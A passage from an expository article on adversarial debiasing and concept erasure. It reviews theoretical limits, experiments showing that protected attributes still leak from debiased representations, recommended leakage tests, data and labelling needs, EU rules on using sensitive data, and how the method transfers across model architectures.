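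where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates in either group, and the equality of odds gap is the larger of the differences in those two rates between the groups. On the census test set, a predictor with a TPR 50 points above its FPR must have gaps that add up to at least 9.5 points.

Matsui Smola and Smola compared this limit with results from three methods of learning fair representations, one of which used an adversary. Most results fell well below the limit, so these methods gave up more predictive power than necessary. Randomised thresholds for each group came much closer to the limit, but they require knowing each person's group.

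Concept erasure removes an attribute from finished representations. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure (2025)* derives an upper limit on how much other information can survive: H(X|Z), the entropy that remains in the original representation X once the protected attribute Z is known. The analysis assumes a finite number of possible representations, each belonging to only one group. With two equally large groups, erasure therefore loses at least one bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

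The proposed method reaches this limit if the groups' distributions match after relabelling. Suppose half of men have representation *a* and half have *b*, while half of women have *c* and half have *d*. Merging *a* with *c* and *b* with *d* hides sex and loses nothing else. If 90% of women have *c* instead, this merger no longer hides sex, and perfect erasure has to destroy more information.

Losing only one bit can still greatly reduce accuracy on a particular task. If people with *a* usually repay loans and people with *c* usually don't, the merged value predicts repayment poorly. The limit on retained information therefore doesn't replace Zhao and Gordon's limit on accuracy.

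Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that perfect erasure of Z can preserve all the other information in a representation if that information is independent of Z. If it isn't, some of it also reveals Z, so no method can erase Z completely and keep all of it. In their simulation, small departures from independence caused only small losses. Like the 2018 propositions, their guarantees describe an ideal solution and don't show that training finds it.

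*Nonlinear Concept Erasure (2025)* reports that removing a few dimensions from a representation can make an attribute much harder to recover, but strong erasure often requires removing many. Past a certain point, removing more barely improved erasure and significantly harmed the representation's other uses. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that erasure did less damage to the representations of more capable models, which separate different attributes more cleanly.

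## Is the attribute gone when the adversary fails?

When an adversary performs at chance level, the attribute may be gone, or that particular adversary may be unable to detect it. To tell which, researchers freeze the finished model and train a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the attribute. In an often-cited test on Twitter messages, attackers scored 6 to 13 percentage points above chance although the adversary's accuracy had stayed near 50%. In a follow-up, researchers questioned how far those results generalise, but tests from 2026 found similar gaps in other kinds of model.

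### Why an adversary can miss the attribute

The adversary trains against a model that changes at every step. As in the earlier example of high and low scores, the model can cause the adversary to predict wrongly for a while by reversing a pattern instead of removing it. If the reversals continue, the adversary may be right only about half the time on average. But whenever training stops, the pattern still reveals the attribute, and an attacker trained on the frozen model would need only a few examples to learn it.

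An adversary can also miss a pattern that its form can't express, as the linear one did in the previous section, and a logistic adversary has the same weakness. Suppose the representation is a single number h, with distribution N(0, 1) in one group and N(0, 4) in another group of the same size. Both groups have a mean of 0, but the second is twice as spread out. A logistic adversary estimates the probability of the second group as σ(ah + b). Its cross-entropy loss is convex in ah + b, so each group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's mean, h = 0. No value of a therefore does better than a = 0, and with a = 0 the adversary makes the same guess for everyone.

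The group is still detectable. The ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{p_2(h)}{p_1(h)} = \tfrac12\, e^{3h^2/8}, \qquad \text{which exceeds 1 when } |h| > \sqrt{\tfrac83 \ln 2} \approx 1.36.$$

The two groups still differ in the spread of h. Assigning everyone with |h| above 1.36 to the second group, and everyone else to the first, is right for 83% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 66% overall. The gradient that the logistic adversary passes back is proportional to a, so at a = 0 it is zero and training doesn't change the difference in spread.

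He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal means prevent a linear classifier from achieving any gain in a convex loss, but not in some other measures, such as how well a score ranks people. In the example, the linear rule "h is above 1.36" identifies the group 58% of the time.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, a study of face recognition, express the general problem as a bound. For any attacker, the information I(Z; R) that a representation R contains about the protected attribute Z satisfies

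$$I(Z;R) \ge H(Z) - \text{the attacker's average loss}.$$

An average attacker loss below H(Z) therefore proves that the attribute is present. If the loss equals H(Z), the bound shows only that the information is at least zero, which is true of every representation.

### The Twitter experiments

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) represented each tweet with an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. From this representation, a classifier predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary with gradient reversal was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age. The attacker had the same form as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and was trained on the same tweets. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

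| Main task | Protected attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 75.6% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 72.5% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was within four points of 50% in all four cases, and 49.0% on sentiment and race. The adversary and the attacker had the same form, so a difference in what they could express can't explain the gap between their accuracies. A more likely explanation is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained against it. Adversarial training did remove some information, since an attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race was higher without it, at 64.5%.

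Overfitting could also have produced the gap, if the network had learned to hide the attribute only in its training tweets. To check this, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers were right 58% to 64% of the time, so the attribute was still present even in the tweets the adversary had trained on. On 166,000 new tweets from the same collection, the attacker for sentiment and race was right 59.7% of the time, which was better than before.

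Rare words may be part of the reason. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times and looked for tweets whose race label at least nine of the ten attackers predicted correctly. Words found only in these tweets were significantly rarer than words found only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word seldom appears in training, so its vector gets few updates and can stay typical of one group.

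### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, a higher weight on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. They tested these on the balanced tweets and on an unbalanced version in which each sentiment came mostly from one racial group. They still trained and tested the attackers on balanced data, because otherwise an attacker could have guessed race from the sentiment alone. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race.

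| Adversary | Balanced data | Unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| One, 300 units | 56.0% | 60.6% |
| One, 500 to 8,000 units | 56.2–58.1% | 63.8–69.4% |
| One, with 1.5 to 3 times the weight | 57.3–60.2% | 62.0–68.2% |
| Two | 57.4% | 70.8% |
| Three | 56.5% | 67.9% |
| Five | 54.8% | 58.6% |

Only the group of five adversaries improved on the original adversary. Every larger adversary increased leakage, especially on the unbalanced data. A larger network can express more patterns, but it may not learn them before the representation changes again.

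The best settings also depended on the attribute. An adversary with 8,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 55.4% but raised it for age from 57.3% to 59.8%. Strengthening the adversarial training eventually interfered with the main task. With five adversaries, sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. With ten adversaries, or with five times the original weight, the network never learned the task.

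Adversaries in a group can all learn the same pattern. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) added a penalty that is lowest when the adversaries' hidden layers are at right angles to one another, so that each has to find a different pattern. They used similar tweets, with race and sentiment correlated in the training data but not in the test data. The model was a fixed, pretrained encoder followed by two trainable layers. They averaged the results over ten runs and measured leakage with a linear attacker.

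| Training | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Leakage from hidden layer | Leakage from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Diverse adversaries gave the smallest gap in true positive rates and more consistent results than ordinary ones. Accuracy also rose, probably because relying on race no longer helped on balanced test data. But an attacker could still predict race from the hidden layer almost as well as before. Han and colleagues partly blame the fixed encoder, which the adversaries could not change. Their results also show that a model's decisions can become much fairer even when little information about the protected attribute has been removed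 from its representation.

### Does the leakage generalise?

A year after the Twitter study, Elazar and four other researchers re-examined it in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva et al., 2019). They argued that an attacker may succeed by using patterns that occur by chance in one dataset. For instance, if a few young authors in a sample happen to tweet about the same concert, an attacker can use the concert to guess age in that sample but not in others.

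They trained new attackers on the gender and age data and tested them on authors not in the training data, other Twitter collections and other kinds of text. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

| Test data | Age: no adversary | Age: with adversary | Gender: no adversary | Gender: with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| 100 other Twitter authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
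| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

On data from outside the original collection, most attackers did little better than guessing, even against the model without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the 2018 experiments had not established that either model would be biased on new data. This is a serious objection to the gender and age results, because a test on new data can't show whether the adversary works if even the model without one doesn't leak the attribute there.

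Barrett and colleagues themselves say that the objection leaves the main warning from 2018 intact. The adversary performed at chance on data from which an attacker could still recover the attribute, so its score was misleading whatever the source of the pattern. Even in the stricter test, on new authors from the same collection, attackers still identified age and gender significantly better than chance when the adversary was used, and the age attacker reached 55.1% on blogs.

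Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which had produced the highest leakage in 2018. An algorithm had assigned the race labels using each tweet's location and words, and the labels stood for African-American and Standard American English. Dialect is less likely than a shared topic to be specific to one sample. The 59.7% result on unseen tweets supports this, though those tweets came from the same collection.

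An attacker can also fail on new data because it was trained on examples from a different population. Öztürk and colleagues removed ethnicity from face recognition vectors and tested attackers on a second set of photographs. At one setting, attackers trained on the original photographs identified ethnicity with 36.2% accuracy, where chance was 25%. Attackers trained on half of the people in the second set and tested on the other half reached 53.4%. An attacker's failure on new data is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is gone, because a real attacker may have labelled examples from the same population as that data.

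### Leakage and use are different things

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that an attribute can be present in a representation without affecting the model's predictions, so an attacker's success doesn't prove that debiasing failed. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an adversary can be exactly as accurate on a representation that uses the attribute as on one that doesn't.

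In an invented example, four job applicants each have a skill score m and a gender p, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. The model must predict whether m is positive, and it may pass on only one number.

| Applicant | m | p | Clean model: m | Mixed model: 0.8m + 0.6p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, suitable | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Clearly suitable | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Borderline, unsuitable | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.76 |
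| Clearly unsuitable | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1.00 |

Both models classify all four applicants correctly by the sign of the number. They also rank the applicants in the same order, so cut-offs on either model's numbers can predict gender equally well. But the mixed model uses gender, and training may favor it because its nearest applicant to the boundary is 0.76 away, compared with 0.2 away in the other model. The mixed model would give a woman with a skill score of 0.2 a number of −0.44 and misclassify her.

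To measure use directly, Kumar and colleagues look at the minority group, meaning the examples that break the usual link between the label and the attribute. They compare the model's accuracy on this group with that of a clean model, trained on examples that all have the same value of the attribute:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the tested model on the minority group}}{\text{accuracy of the clean model on the minority group}}\,\right|.$$

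If the clean model is right for 80% of the group and the tested model for 60%, the score is 0.25.

They then applied adversarial training to a pretrained language model. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". The adversary lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, the score was not significantly lower than after ordinary training. In another test, adversarial training caused a model that did not use the attribute to begin using it, so the method can be worse than no debiasing.

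The spuriousness score also has a weakness, because it requires a good clean model for comparison. But a later image study, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), supports the distinction between leakage and use. It compared models trained on biased data with models trained on balanced data. The attribute was about equally easy to recover from both, but those trained on balanced data were much more accurate on the group for which each model was least accurate.

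### Leakage tests from 2026

Recent studies have repeated the comparison between adversary and attacker on very different data. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity and used an adversary to remove other attributes of the samples, such as the dataset they came from. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as intended, but a simple logistic regression trained afterwards as the attacker could still recover considerable information about those attributes. This leakage mostly fell as they strengthened the adversary, but not steadily.

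In one version of Öztürk and colleagues' system, the adversary identified gender with at most 51.8% accuracy across four strengths, while a new attacker reached at least 62.2%. The adversary received a randomly perturbed copy of each face vector, but the attacker received the vector that the system would store.

The choice of vector also mattered in a test on a language model. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to summarise hospital records while an adversary tried to predict the patient's recorded race. The five groups were the same size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

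| What the attacker received | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vector for the last word of the prompt, no adversary | 22–23% |
| Same vector, with adversary, after 1,200 steps | 20–21% |
| Same vector, with adversary, after 2,000 steps | 23% |
| Average of the vectors for all words, with adversary | 27–33% |
| The generated summary, with adversary | 30% |

The adversary succeeded with the last word's vector, but that vector had little leakage to remove, and the leakage returned with further training. The average vector from the same model leaked much more because the adversary had never received it. The model's summaries also leaked, but so did summaries written by clinicians, so some of the clues to the attribute probably lie in the medical facts.

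A weak attacker can miss leakage, just as a weak adversary can. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tested several image transmission systems twice, the second time with a larger attacker that trained for ten times as long. On photographs of celebrities, measured leakage from the same adversarially trained system rose from 0.552 to 0.571. The type of attacker can matter far more than its size. After Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE, which protects only against linear classifiers, a linear attacker identified gender with 48.0% accuracy and a neural network with 96.0%. In another of their tests, the neural network scored 50.0%, but an attacker that compared each face with its nearest neighbours reached 64.3%.

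Leakage can also cancel out across people with different labels. Take the two groups of loan applicants from the earlier examples, where 60% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, and suppose a representation consists of one number:

| | Repayers | Defaulters | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 0 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 |
| Group B | 7 | 2 | 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3 |

Because the averages are equal, a logistic attacker can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But the same kind of attacker identifies the group perfectly among repayers alone or defaulters alone. He and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays. After they applied LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, an attacker that received only the representations did worse than one that guessed from the diagnosis alone. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

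An attacker who knows only the label can predict the protected attribute with an AUC of ½ plus half the difference in base rates between the groups. In the census test set, where the label is income and the base rates for men and women differ by 19.1 points, this is about 0.60. A higher AUC proves that the representation reveals more about sex than income does, but a lower one doesn't rule it out.

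One of the 2026 results shows that an adversary can hide an attribute from several kinds of attacker, though the system then recognises noticeably fewer matching faces. The final version of Öztürk and colleagues' system also trains against a classifier, but it uses a simple linear transformation that starts from the main directions of variation in the data. The strongest of four kinds of attacker identified gender with at most 52.5% accuracy. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the system recognised 82.4% of matching faces, down from 97.6% before removal.

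### How to test a debiased model

No set of attackers can prove that an attribute is gone, but a good test would catch the failures described above.

1. **Attack the finished model.** Freeze it, ignore the adversary's score and train new attackers on the exact output or vector that others will receive. Repeat the test after any further training.
2. **Use several kinds of attacker.** Include a linear model, a neural network larger than the adversary and a nearest-neighbour method. Standardise their inputs, tune them properly and report the most successful one.
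3. **Test on new people and new data.** No person should appear in both the attacker's training data and its test data. Try a second dataset too, and train some attackers on examples from the population where the model will be used.
4. **Use the right baselines.** Run the same attackers on the model without an adversary and on the true label alone. If the goal is equality of odds, also test for leakage separately among people with the same label.
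5. **Check that the model still works.** Two of the systems in Öztürk and colleagues' comparison hid gender only by giving nearly everyone the same vector, and they recognised fewer than 0.1% of matching faces.
6. **Measure the decisions as well.** Compare error rates between groups, including the minority groups in which the usual link between label and attribute is broken. Kumar and colleagues also recommend applying the method to a model that doesn't use the attribute, to make sure that it doesn't start to.

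## Does the method really need no change to the data?

Adversarial debiasing can train on the original examples unchanged, so the claim is true in a narrow sense. But the method needs a record of the protected attribute for at least some of the people in the dataset, which many datasets lack. Someone also has to choose which of those people the adversary trains on, and that choice affects the kind of fairness that results.

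### What the claim covers

Zhang and colleagues make the claim only about their word embeddings. A broader reading is that an organisation doesn't have to rebalance or rewrite its examples, generate artificial ones or find a separate unbiased dataset.

Reweighting, by contrast, gives an example with attribute z and label y the weight

$$\frac{P(Z=z)\,P(Y=y)}{P(Z=z,\,Y=y)},$$

so rare combinations count more. Counterfactual augmentation adds new examples. For text, it copies each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "he is a doctor" also appears as "she is a doctor", and trains on both. This requires a list of words to swap and some care with grammar, since "her" can become "him" or "his". For a table, the equivalent is to copy each row with a different value of Z and the same label.

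Both methods finish before training starts, and neither checks the model's predictions. The table shows why this matters, using the earlier artificial example in which the input u is on average one unit higher when the protected attribute r is 1. It gives the share of each group that the best model for each training set would classify as positive.

| Treatment of the data | r = 0 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
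| None | 50% | 92% |
| Reweighting | 72% | 77% |
| Added copies with r flipped | 61% | 84% |
| Added copies with r flipped and u shifted to match | 76% | 76% |
| None, but with an adversary | 76% | 76% |

Reweighting makes the labels independent of r, but the predictions still differ slightly between the groups. Adding a copy of each example with only r flipped makes the r column useless, so the result is the same as deleting it. If the copies also move u up or down by one unit, u − r is the same in both versions of each example, and the best model is the one that adversarial training produces. But making these copies requires knowing how r affects u. Adversarial training doesn't require this knowledge, which is an advantage in a table with dozens of proxies.

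### Balanced data can still leak

Balancing the data often fails to hide the protected attribute, which is another argument for the method. Elazar and Goldberg also attacked models they had trained without an adversary. In their balanced data, every combination of task label and attribute was equally common. The table gives the attackers' accuracy, where chance is again 50%.

| Main task | Protected attribute | Balanced data | Unbalanced data |
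|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Balancing reduced leakage in every case but never came close to eliminating it. It stops race from helping to predict the label, but the network still has to represent the wording of the text, which reveals race.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found the same problem with images. Their models identified objects in the COCO photo collection and activities in another, imSitu. To balance the data, they removed images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. An attacker could then predict gender from the true labels only 53% to 54% of the time, down from about 68%. Predicting gender from the models' outputs remained much easier. In the table, F1 measures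 how well a model performs its main task, and higher is better.

| Training | COCO: leakage | F1 | imSitu: leakage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70.5% | 53.8 | 76.9% | 40.1 |
| Balanced data | 63.2% | 42.9 | 74.8% | 33.9 |
| Original data with adversary | 64.9% | 52.5 | 62.7% | 37.9 |
| Balanced data with adversary | 54.9% | 39.0 | 57.5% | 30.4 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on features nobody has labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. Since children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, it will predict cooking too often for women. A researcher can't balance how often children appear with men and women without labelling the children, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

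Balancing need not lower F1 as much as the comparison suggests. Wang and colleagues discarded almost three-quarters of COCO's training images, which probably explains much of the fall. Reweighting would have kept all the images, but it probably would not have solved the leakage, because it can't balance unlabelled features either.

On imSitu, the adversary clearly did better than balancing the data. On COCO, it left slightly more leakage but preserved far more of the model's performance. Leakage was lowest when Wang and colleagues combined the adversary with balancing, so changing the data can help even when the method doesn't require it.

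### What the method still needs

The adversary needs a value of Z for each example it trains on, or a rule for producing one, such as the ten word pairs in the embedding experiment. The method also needs the training data and access to the model's weights. Kenna's version, which retrained the word vectors, also needed the original text.

Finally, someone has to choose the adversary's training examples. Beutel and colleagues use separate data for the main task and the adversary, so the adversary's examples can be few and unrepresentative. Training the adversary on examples with only one label changes the target from demographic parity to equality of opportunity. Beutel and colleagues give the example of a filter for dangerous content that should not be biased by topic. If the adversary trains only on harmless items, the filter has to treat those items alike whatever their topic, but it can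 still learn that certain slurs indicate danger on a particular topic. Madras and colleagues instead use a different adversary objective for each definition of fairness, and they also found the choice of objective crucial.

The proportions of repayers and defaulters in the adversary's sample matter too. The invented lender from the first section approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups, but 52% of all applicants in group A and 24% in group B. If the adversary trains on 50 repayers and 50 defaulters from each group, the lender approves 40 + 5 = 45 people in both. The adversary then can't predict an applicant's group from the lender's decisions, so it no longer pushes the lender's model towards demographic parity.

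Balancing the adversary's data doesn't enforce equality of odds either. If the lender approved 60% of group B's repayers and 30% of its defaulters, the total would still be 45. A team that balances the data to stabilize training may therefore change its fairness target without noticing.

Beutel and colleagues often needed labels for only 500 people, but finding the right 500 can require asking many more. In the census test set, 15% of high earners are women. To find 250 high-earning women for a balanced sample, a researcher who knew everyone's income but not their sex would have to ask roughly 1,600 high earners their sex. If a group makes up 5% of the population, finding 250 members at random would require asking roughly 5,000 people.

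### When the labels are missing, wrong or too coarse

If Z is missing for some people, the adversary can train on the rest. This works well if the two sets of people are similar. If those who decline to state their ethnicity differ from those who answer, the adversary may never train on the patterns that reveal their ethnicity.

Random errors in the labels do less damage than one might expect. Suppose Z has two values and each recorded label Z̃ is wrong with probability e, regardless of anything else about the person. Then

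$$P(\tilde Z=1 \mid \hat y) = e + (1-2e)\,P(Z=1 \mid \hat y).$$

Unless e is exactly ½, the left side is the same for every prediction only if P(Z = 1 | ŷ) is too. A predictor that defeats every possible adversary on the faulty labels therefore satisfies demographic parity on the true ones. But the faulty labels give the adversary a weaker signal. With two equal groups and e = 0.2, an adversary that guesses the true attribute correctly 60% of the time matches the recorded one only 56% of the time, so small leaks are easier to miss.

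Systematic errors in the labels are worse. For example, an algorithm assigned Elazar and Goldberg's race labels based partly on wording. They kept only labels with more than 80% confidence, but a Black author who writes in Standard American English could still easily be mislabeled. An adversary trained on such labels pushes the model to remove signs of dialect, but other signs of race may remain.

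Labels can also be accurate but too coarse. In Madras and colleagues' medical experiment, the labels recorded only whether a patient was above or below 70, so the adversaries could not penalise a model for treating people of 30 and 69 differently.

Intersecting groups cause a similar problem. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four groups:

| | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
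| Women approved | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Men approved | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Separate adversaries for sex and age can both fail even when young women are much less likely to get a loan than young men. A single adversary that predicts the four combinations of sex and age would detect the difference. But each combination has fewer examples, and each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of combinations.

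### Debiasing without protected labels

Two methods from 2026 use no protected labels, although neither uses an adversary. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used people's descriptions of themselves on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its models predicted whether an answer was helpful. The method finds the directions in the answer's representation that vary most closely with the answer writer's profile text and removes 50 of them.

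They compared this with a version that uses labels for the attribute itself. The table shows four of their 20 comparisons, averaged over three language models. The values are gaps in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points (for countries, twice the standard deviation).

| Site and attribute | No removal | Using labels | Using profile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
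| Mathematics, reputation | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Super User, gender | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| English, level of activity | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

Profile text gave a smaller gap than labels in 13 of the 20 comparisons, the same gap in two and a larger one in five. Shao and colleagues think profile text often does better because a label is a coarse summary, while a profile contains place names, employers and signs of seniority. But accuracy was lower with profile text in all 20 comparisons. The profile-text version also removed more directions than the label-based version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the text. Removing 50 random directions usually changed the gaps much less, which shows that the profiles supplied useful information.

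The results for gender are weak evidence. Shao and colleagues inferred gender from users' names, and on Stack Overflow the gap grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, used proxies in place of the protected attribute. Their models predicted features of faces, such as whether a person has a big nose. For each model, they found the other labelled features across which its accuracy varied most, then trained it to separate every combination of those features and the target. The idea is that some of these features will correlate with sex or age. For the big-nose model, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 2.7 points to 1.1, or to 0.7 when the method used sex itself.

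The method also narrowed accuracy gaps between groups defined by both sex and age. With two extra features per model, the average gap across the predicted features fell from 8.6 to 6.3 points on one dataset and from 8.4 to 7.0 on another. When Majumdar and colleagues trained only on the target, the bias remained high. The method therefore replaces protected labels with other labels and depends on those being good proxies.

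Two groups can also have equal accuracy but different kinds of errors. The ordinary model predicted that no one had a fringe, so it missed every fringe in both sexes. The new method reduced the accuracy gap between the sexes from 10.7 points to 0.1, but it missed 33% of men's fringes and 20% of women's. The model was far more useful, but the gap in false negative rates grew from zero to 13 points.

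### What EU law allows

Collecting labels for Z can be a legal problem as well as a practical one. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing data that reveal characteristics such as race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so the 2018 census experiment would not have needed an exception, but an adversary that predicts race would.

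The EU's AI Act created a further exception for correcting bias. Its original Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024) examines in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or put them on the market. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The new article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. One example in the regulation is a tool that scores applications for public permits.

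An organisation may use special categories of data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- It allows only authorised people to see the data and documents their access.
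- It gives no other party access to them.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The National Law Review reported that the European data protection authorities had asked in January for the permission to stay clearly limited and apply only where strictly necessary. The wider permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, but providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their datasets for it, even if they leave the data unmodified. That duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare.

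If methods such as Shao and colleagues' prove equally effective, the first condition could make it harder to justify using protected labels. But these methods may not avoid the problem, because a profile can itself reveal someone's ethnicity or religion.

The adversary needs Z only during training, so a predictor that doesn't take Z as an input can keep working after the organisation deletes the labels under the deletion rule. But if the organisation later retrains the model, it will need labels again to debias it and test it for leakage. The rule is a poor fit for a predictor like the one in the artificial example, which needs the protected attribute for every decision. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but it is doubtful whether that covers asking every new applicant for their race.

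## Why does the method not carry over automatically to a new architecture?

The 2018 update rule works with any predictor trained by gradients. But someone has to retune it for each new model and decide where to attach the adversary, and the same procedure can affect two models differently. Decision trees and models available only through an interface need a different approach because they don't supply the gradient the rule uses.

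### What "model-agnostic" can mean

Zhang and colleagues argue that the method is "model-agnostic" only in the sense that it can run on any model trained with gradients. They don't argue that the same settings will work on all of these models or that the results will be equally good. Their questions for future work include how to stabilise training and whether more complex predictors need more complex adversaries.

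A simple adversary is probably enough when the label and the protected attribute are both discrete. If the prediction and the label are each yes or no, the adversary can receive only four combinations of inputs. The best possible adversary is then a table of four probabilities, one for each combination, regardless of the predictor's size.

During training, however, the adversary receives a score, which can take many values and may reveal the group in a complicated way. The argument also fails for an adversary attached to a hidden layer, because a larger predictor's hidden layers usually output more numbers.

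### Three image classifiers

The method transferred easily in a study of photographs. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary to three classifiers that recognise 200 activities in the imSitu collection. All three use CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and text into comparable vectors.

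One classifier predicts the activity directly from the image's vector. The other two are concept bottleneck models, which first score the image on a long list of concepts, such as "a stove", and then predict the activity from those scores. The sparse version limits the number of links between concepts and activities, and the top-k version keeps only each image's highest concept scores.

Tong and colleagues measured bias amplification, which is how much easier it is to predict gender from the model's answers than from the true labels, with enough random errors added to the labels to match the model's performance.

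| Classifier | Accuracy: before | after | Bias amplification: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44.10% | 42.83% | 8.68% | 7.21% |
| Concepts, sparse | 41.51% | 40.06% | 8.19% | 6.87% |
| Concepts, top-k | 43.35% | 42.69% | 7.84% | 6.29% |

The improvement was similar in all three, at 1.3 to 1.6 points. The paper's text gives the loss of accuracy as 0.7 to 1.3 points, but its figures show a loss of 1.45 points for the sparse model.

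These results support the claim that the method transfers, but only between small classifiers that share an encoder. Training changed the final layer but not the CLIP encoder, so the study did not compare three different image networks. Most of the bias amplification remained in every case.

### Which layer should the adversary read?

An adversary attached to a hidden layer can work only if the protected attribute can be removed from that layer, and different architectures store information in different places.

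Elazar and Goldberg tested this by swapping parts between two of their tweet encoders, one trained without an adversary and the other against five. Each encoder had word embeddings and a recurrent part that combined them into one vector. The table shows how accurately a new attacker could predict race from each combination, where chance is 50%.

| | Embeddings trained without adversary | Embeddings trained with adversaries |
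|---|---|---|
| Recurrent part trained without adversary | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent part trained with adversaries | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Replacing only the recurrent part reduced leakage by about five points, while replacing only the embeddings increased it by about three. Most of the leakage therefore came from the recurrent part, and debiased word vectors alone would not have helped this model.

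The parts of the mixed encoders had not been trained together, which could have distorted the result. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training new sentiment classifiers on the mixed encoders. The classifiers were right 65.4% and 60.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% and 63.8% for the original pair, so the mixed encoders still worked reasonably well.

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use attention instead of recurrence. Each word or image patch has a query vector and a key vector. The match between one item's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them.

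*Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment* (2023) examined these vectors in a smile detector that was meant to ignore high cheekbones. Among smiling faces, the average queries for faces with and without high cheekbones were 5.82 apart, and the average keys were 3.07 apart. Among faces that weren't smiling, the distances were 2.4 and 0.49. Debiasing aimed at the queries brought the two groups closer together. The distances depend partly on how large each kind of vector is, so they are only a rough guide to where the bias lies.

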